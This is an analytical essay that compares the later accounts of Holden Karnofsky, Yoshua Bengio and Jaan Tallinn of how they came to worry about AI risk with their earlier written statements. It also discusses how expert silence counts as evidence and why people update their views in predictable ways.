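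He had also read nearly all of the Sequences by then, including Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson. He enjoyed them, but said they contained very little he would have disagreed with beforehand and had little bearing on his objections. Conversion accounts rarely include readers like him, who liked the essays but did not change their minds about AI.

Karnofsky ended his critique by saying what might change his mind. One thing was a good answer to his objections, and he promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. Another was the Institute gaining "more impressive achievements and/or endorsements". He made this prediction about himself two years before Bostrom's book came out, so it helps in checking his later account.

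### What happened between 2012 and 2016

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2012 | Yudkowsky replies to the objection about tools and agents |
| 2013 | Karnofsky moves to San Francisco and meets more people who work on AI |
| January 2014 | He and his colleagues start investigating the risks of advanced AI |
| February 2014 | Stuart Russell tells a GiveWell researcher that those risks need attention now |
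| June 2014 | Karnofsky writes that he hopes to make AI risk a priority |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain |
| Early 2015 | AI researchers attend a conference on the subject and sign an open letter, and Elon Musk gives $10 million for research |
| March 2015 | GiveWell calls the conference "a major update" |

Karnofsky says in his 2016 account that "the most dramatic update" came from the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it. But he had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message was very similar to what the Institute had been arguing without much success. He thought Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully, but he had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book.

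Bostrom's *Superintelligence* got a lot of favourable attention, and Russell agreed publicly that there was a problem. Karnofsky read the criticisms, including some by AI researchers, and didn't find them convincing. He saw no researcher make his own argument about tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues couldn't already have had a strong rebuttal that they hadn't shared.

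The lack of a strong rebuttal from experts gave Karnofsky some evidence that they didn't have one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose he had thought it 80% likely that experts knew of a strong rebuttal, and 90% likely that, if they did, one of them would produce it when a book on the subject became famous. When nobody did, the probability that they had a rebuttal would drop to about 29%. This result depends heavily on the second figure. If experts were so uninterested that there was only a 30% chance that anyone would reply, their silence would lower the probability only to about 74%. Most of the AI experts whom Field surveyed a decade later still didn't know what instrumental convergence was, so many of the silent ones had probably not read Bostrom.

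The conference in early 2015 made Karnofsky more confident that no such rebuttal existed. He says the open letter was too broad for him to read it as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

He lists several other causes. He learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. These methods made him think that an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool. He had assumed people could see how a system reached its answers, and he now thought they might not be able to. He also came to think better of effective altruists, so he trusted their arguments, and he saw more promise in risky long-term projects. The Institute had become better organised. According to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he also met the Institute's staff to discuss strategy in 2013 and 2014.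 During 2015 he came to expect powerful AI sooner.

### Where the records complicate Karnofsky's story

Karnofsky's views had already changed a lot before the public could read the book. GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014), a post by his colleague Alexander Berger, includes a note from Karnofsky and had reader comments by 26 June. He wrote that people might be doing so little about AI risk because they rightly thought nothing needed doing yet, or they might be doing so little even though action had a reasonable chance of helping. His "current guess" was the second. Berger was less keen, and the post mentions internal disagreement.

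Karnofsky quotes this note in 2016, so he wasn't hiding it. The book could still have changed his mind after he wrote the note, because in it he still counted expert opinion as a reason to think that there was little useful work to do. He wanted to go ahead anyway because the stakes were so high. By early 2015 he had stopped treating the experts' lack of interest as evidence against the risk. He doesn't say when he skimmed the book, and if it was in the spring of 2014, the book may already have influenced the June note.

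Russell's support was not entirely news either. Karnofsky lists it as part of the reaction to *Superintelligence*, but his own organisation had known about it for months. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell was already telling Berger and Jacob Steinhardt that the reasons for putting off the subject had become weaker, and the June post named Russell among those concerned. Karnofsky wasn't on the call, though, and a public statement may well have impressed him more than a colleague's notes.

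In the same conversation Russell distinguished between intelligent agents and "theorem-provers", systems that can only judge whether a statement is true. He thought theorem-provers would be less risky but still somewhat dangerous, depending on what people did with the answers. This is close to Karnofsky's distinction between agents and tools. Karnofsky is right that Russell didn't use it as a reason not to worry. But Karnofsky inferred from the experts' silence that the distinction might not matter at all, when Russell, a leading expert, had thought it worth making.

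Karnofsky may also have ranked the causes later. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (March 2015) called the conference a major update and mentioned *Superintelligence* only as a source of arguments that GiveWell wanted experts to assess. Eighteen months later, Karnofsky ranked the book and its reception first. This is only weak evidence that he thought differently in March 2015, because the post was a progress report on several risks, including pandemics and solar storms, and there was no reason for it to describe his private thoughts.

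His 2016 account mostly matches his old posts, partly because he had them in front of him as he wrote and linked to them. That makes it more accurate than most accounts, but we can learn little from it about how well he would have remembered his views without the posts.

### Was Karnofsky persuaded by argument?

Bostrom's argument directly persuaded Karnofsky of very little, since he already knew most of it. He could truthfully have said that he would think much the same if he had never read *Superintelligence*. But if Bostrom had never written it, AI researchers would have had less to react to, and Karnofsky might have changed his mind later or less.

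Reputation partly persuaded Karnofsky. He had said in 2012 that endorsements would move him, and they did. Yudkowsky had answered his point about tools directly in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, two years before the book. Karnofsky replied in the comments but doesn't list the exchange among the things that changed his mind. He lost much of his confidence in the distinction between tools and agents only after he saw that experts weren't using it and learned how they were building new systems.

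But he didn't simply adopt the experts' opinion, since most of them had none. Based on his theory about why they were silent, he expected them to demolish Bostrom's book, and they didn't. He also had to judge their criticisms for himself. I would call that reasoning from evidence, though the evidence was about other people.

He had found the subject fascinating since 2007 but stayed unconvinced for seven years, so a prior leaning can't explain much of the change. His growing respect for effective altruists is a better explanation. He admits that it made him trust their arguments, and he may also have respected them more because they seemed to have been right about AI.

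Karnofsky doesn't say in 2016 whether he still held his third objection from 2012, that the Institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump. Garfinkel made much the same criticism of Bostrom in 2018. So Karnofsky may have been right that experts had no strong rebuttal ready in 2014, but someone could still find one later.

Holden Karnofsky's acknowledgements in *The Most Important Century* name Bostrom only as a general influence. That is consistent with his 2016 account, which says that few of his ideas came from reading *Superintelligence*.

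### What Bengio said before ChatGPT

In the summer of 2023, Bengio said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his belief that AI research was on a good path, and that *Human Compatible* had not. His earlier statements mostly support this account.

In January 2016 the journalist Will Knight asked Bengio about AI that could improve itself and become hard to control. Bengio answered that machines improve themselves "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways" (Knight, 2016, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*). He thought people should discuss the long-term consequences of AI, but worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over the world.

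He also told Knight that he would say a machine understood language if it could read a paragraph and give reasonable answers to any question about it, and he said, "We are still far from that." Less than seven years later, ChatGPT could do this fairly well. He had described the test beforehand, which makes it more believable that ChatGPT was what changed his mind.

Bengio's views weren't completely fixed in those years. A PhD student in his laboratory, commenting on *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a LessWrong post about the 2016 interview, reported several conversations with him and said he "has moved on this issue", presumably towards more concern. Bengio leaves this out of his 2023 essay. In January 2017 he went to a conference on making AI beneficial. Conn (2017) asked him about the highlights in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, and he said he had really enjoyed the economists,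 who spoke about the effects of automation.

In 2019 he endorsed Russell's book. His blurb, quoted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores*, describes the problem as "increasingly intelligent machines that do what we ask but not what we really intend". So he had understood the argument at the time, as he later said. He also took part in a public exchange with Russell and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, about whether AI would seek power. The LessWrong post that records it, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, praises him for facilitating it well, so he must still have had the subject in mind after he finished the book.

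The best evidence that the book didn't change Bengio's general view is his January 2022 essay *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science*. He wrote it in reply to predictions in a Montreal newspaper that AI would soon be a billion times smarter than people. He was confident that people could eventually build AI smarter than themselves, and he called for immediate regulation, but the dangers he described were killer drones, biased decisions and people who would misuse AI for power, money or revenge. He didn't mention AI with the wrong goals or people losing control of it, though he had read Russell more than two years earlier.

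### Where Bengio's accounts differ

The 2022 essay fits less well with the most quoted part of Bengio's story, the drop in his estimate from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years. In January 2022 he gave no estimate. He wrote that there was "no scientific basis for making such predictions", and that the more precise a prediction was, the less people should trust it. He may have had a private guess of decades to centuries that he thought too weak to publish. But in 2023, when he gave his new range with 90% confidence, he didn't mention that he had also changed his mind about whether a scientist should make such forecasts.

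This is the closest either man's record comes to contradicting his later story, and it concerns the size of the change more than its direction. The remembered figure also varies. When Garrison Lovely interviewed Bengio that autumn for Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he described the change as being from 20–100 years to 5–20, and Bengio replied, "Yeah, exactly," although a hundred years is much less than centuries.

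His accounts also give Russell different amounts of credit. In the summer essay, Bengio says that he began to read more about AI safety in 2023 and concluded that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable. In the autumn interview, he traces this realisation back to *Human Compatible*, which had made it "dawn on" him that the problem was not so easy. When his timeline changed, he says, it was like "one plus one equals two". A reader of the summer essay alone might think the book had little effect on him, but the interview implies that it supplied half of the argument. His 2019 blurb supports the interview, because he could already state the problem then. But he wasn't yet using it in his 2022 essay, which fits the summer account better.

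In the interview, Bengio also says that he first came across the idea of extinction by AI about a decade before, and that he supervised David Krueger's master's degree while Krueger was already very concerned about it. For years, neither the idea nor Krueger's concern convinced him. He didn't pay much attention because the danger seemed so far away.

Bengio had also spent over two years on a method that he hoped would give AI the deliberate reasoning it lacked. He thought this reasoning was the main missing piece, so ChatGPT's success without it must have been especially striking to him. An outsider equally impressed by the chatbot would have had less reason to think that the remaining gap would soon close.

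Journalists' versions of Bengio's story also need checking. He wrote the 2023 essay partly to correct a BBC headline that reported he felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never told anyone that. TIME (2023) reports that he had a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, but by his own account he started by looking for its failures, found some, and became more and more impressed over the next month or two. TIME also originally gave May as the month he first spoke out, and had to correct it to March. This error matters for the fourth step of the check because Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May to warn about AI, so the wrong date makes it look as if Bengio followed a famous friend. Bengio says the two reached similar conclusions without talking to each other.

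His feelings have since changed again. The Singju Post (2026) introduces a February 2026 interview by describing his move from deep anxiety to a more optimistic effort to design safe systems. If he now remembers the winter of 2023 as calmer than it was, his essay from that year is the better evidence of how he felt then.

### Accepting an argument without feeling it

Bengio says he understood Russell's argument "intellectually" in 2019 but had not digested what it meant for him emotionally. Joe Carlsmith, who set out the case for AI risk in six premises, describes a similar gap in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had taken the arguments seriously for years, but the danger had not felt quite real to him. Newer AI systems made it feel more real, and he thought he could have predicted that they would.

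Carlsmith argues that if people can predict they will become more worried, they should be more worried already. To be consistent, someone's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 5% and thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will master language within ten years. She knows she would raise her estimate to 30% if that happened and lower it to 1% if it didn't. Her estimate today should then be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 1% = 12.6%, not 5%.

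This doesn't mean Bengio was inconsistent, because he says ChatGPT's mastery of language was completely unexpected. If the researcher gives such an advance only a 5% chance, her estimate today should be about 2.5%, and she can reasonably raise it to 30% if the advance happens. But ChatGPT surprised Bengio mainly about when human-level AI would come. It gave him less reason to change his mind about whether people could control such an AI, a question Russell had written about three years earlier. Still, a shorter timeline leaves less time to find a solution, so it can raise the risk as well as the urgency.

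People can accept an argument for AI risk long before they feel the danger, which makes their old statements harder to interpret. In 2019 someone might have agreed with every step of Russell's argument in conversation and carried on working as if they had never heard it. A researcher who found a record of the conversation would date the change of mind to 2019, while the person would date it to the night they first used ChatGPT. The London cyclist needed several weeks after *Superintelligence* for the danger to feel real, and Bengio needed more than three years and two new AI systems. People probably remember when they became frightened better than when they ran out of objections. If so, they will tend to give too little credit to the text that supplied the argument and too much to whatever made the danger feel real.

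### What Tallinn wrote in 2011

Tallinn said in 2018 that recursive self-improvement had persuaded him more than any other idea. His exchange with Karnofsky in May 2011 is a good check on this, because he was trying to win an argument about the Singularity Institute and nobody had asked him to explain what had persuaded him.

By then Tallinn gave double-digit chances to both "us dying from an AGI disaster" and a very fast takeoff this century. Karnofsky asked why a powerful AI couldn't just make predictions and report them. Tallinn replied that a self-improving AI was more likely to come first, because developers could use its early versions to build the later ones. So he was already relying on recursive self-improvement seven years before he named it as the idea that had convinced him.

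The emails also show how Tallinn responded to an objection. On 12 May he thanked Karnofsky for a scenario that he "hadn't even considered" and said he had no immediate answer. The next day he wrote, "ah, i figured out the answer!" and argued that any such AI would either improve itself, be too weak to matter or become dangerous as soon as someone connected it to a simple program with a goal. When Karnofsky questioned part of this, Tallinn agreed that his wording was too ambiguous and changed it, but kept the conclusion. He could have found an answer within a day because he was defending a fixed belief or because his argument was good enough to cover a case he hadn't thought of, and the emails don't show which.

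They don't show what he believed before he read Yudkowsky either, because he had finished the essays by then, so his record lacks the earlier beliefs that the check starts from.

Dario Amodei's earlier view is on record. He took part in the phone call that began the exchange, long before he co-founded Anthropic, and was more doubtful than Tallinn. He agreed that dangerous possibilities called for caution, but he found the Institute's ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that he thought they most likely wouldn't apply to what happened. He said there might be a bomb, but it might look very different from what they imagined, and trying to defuse it might set it off. An interviewer who asks Amodei today which text or event changed his mind can start by reading him those remarks.
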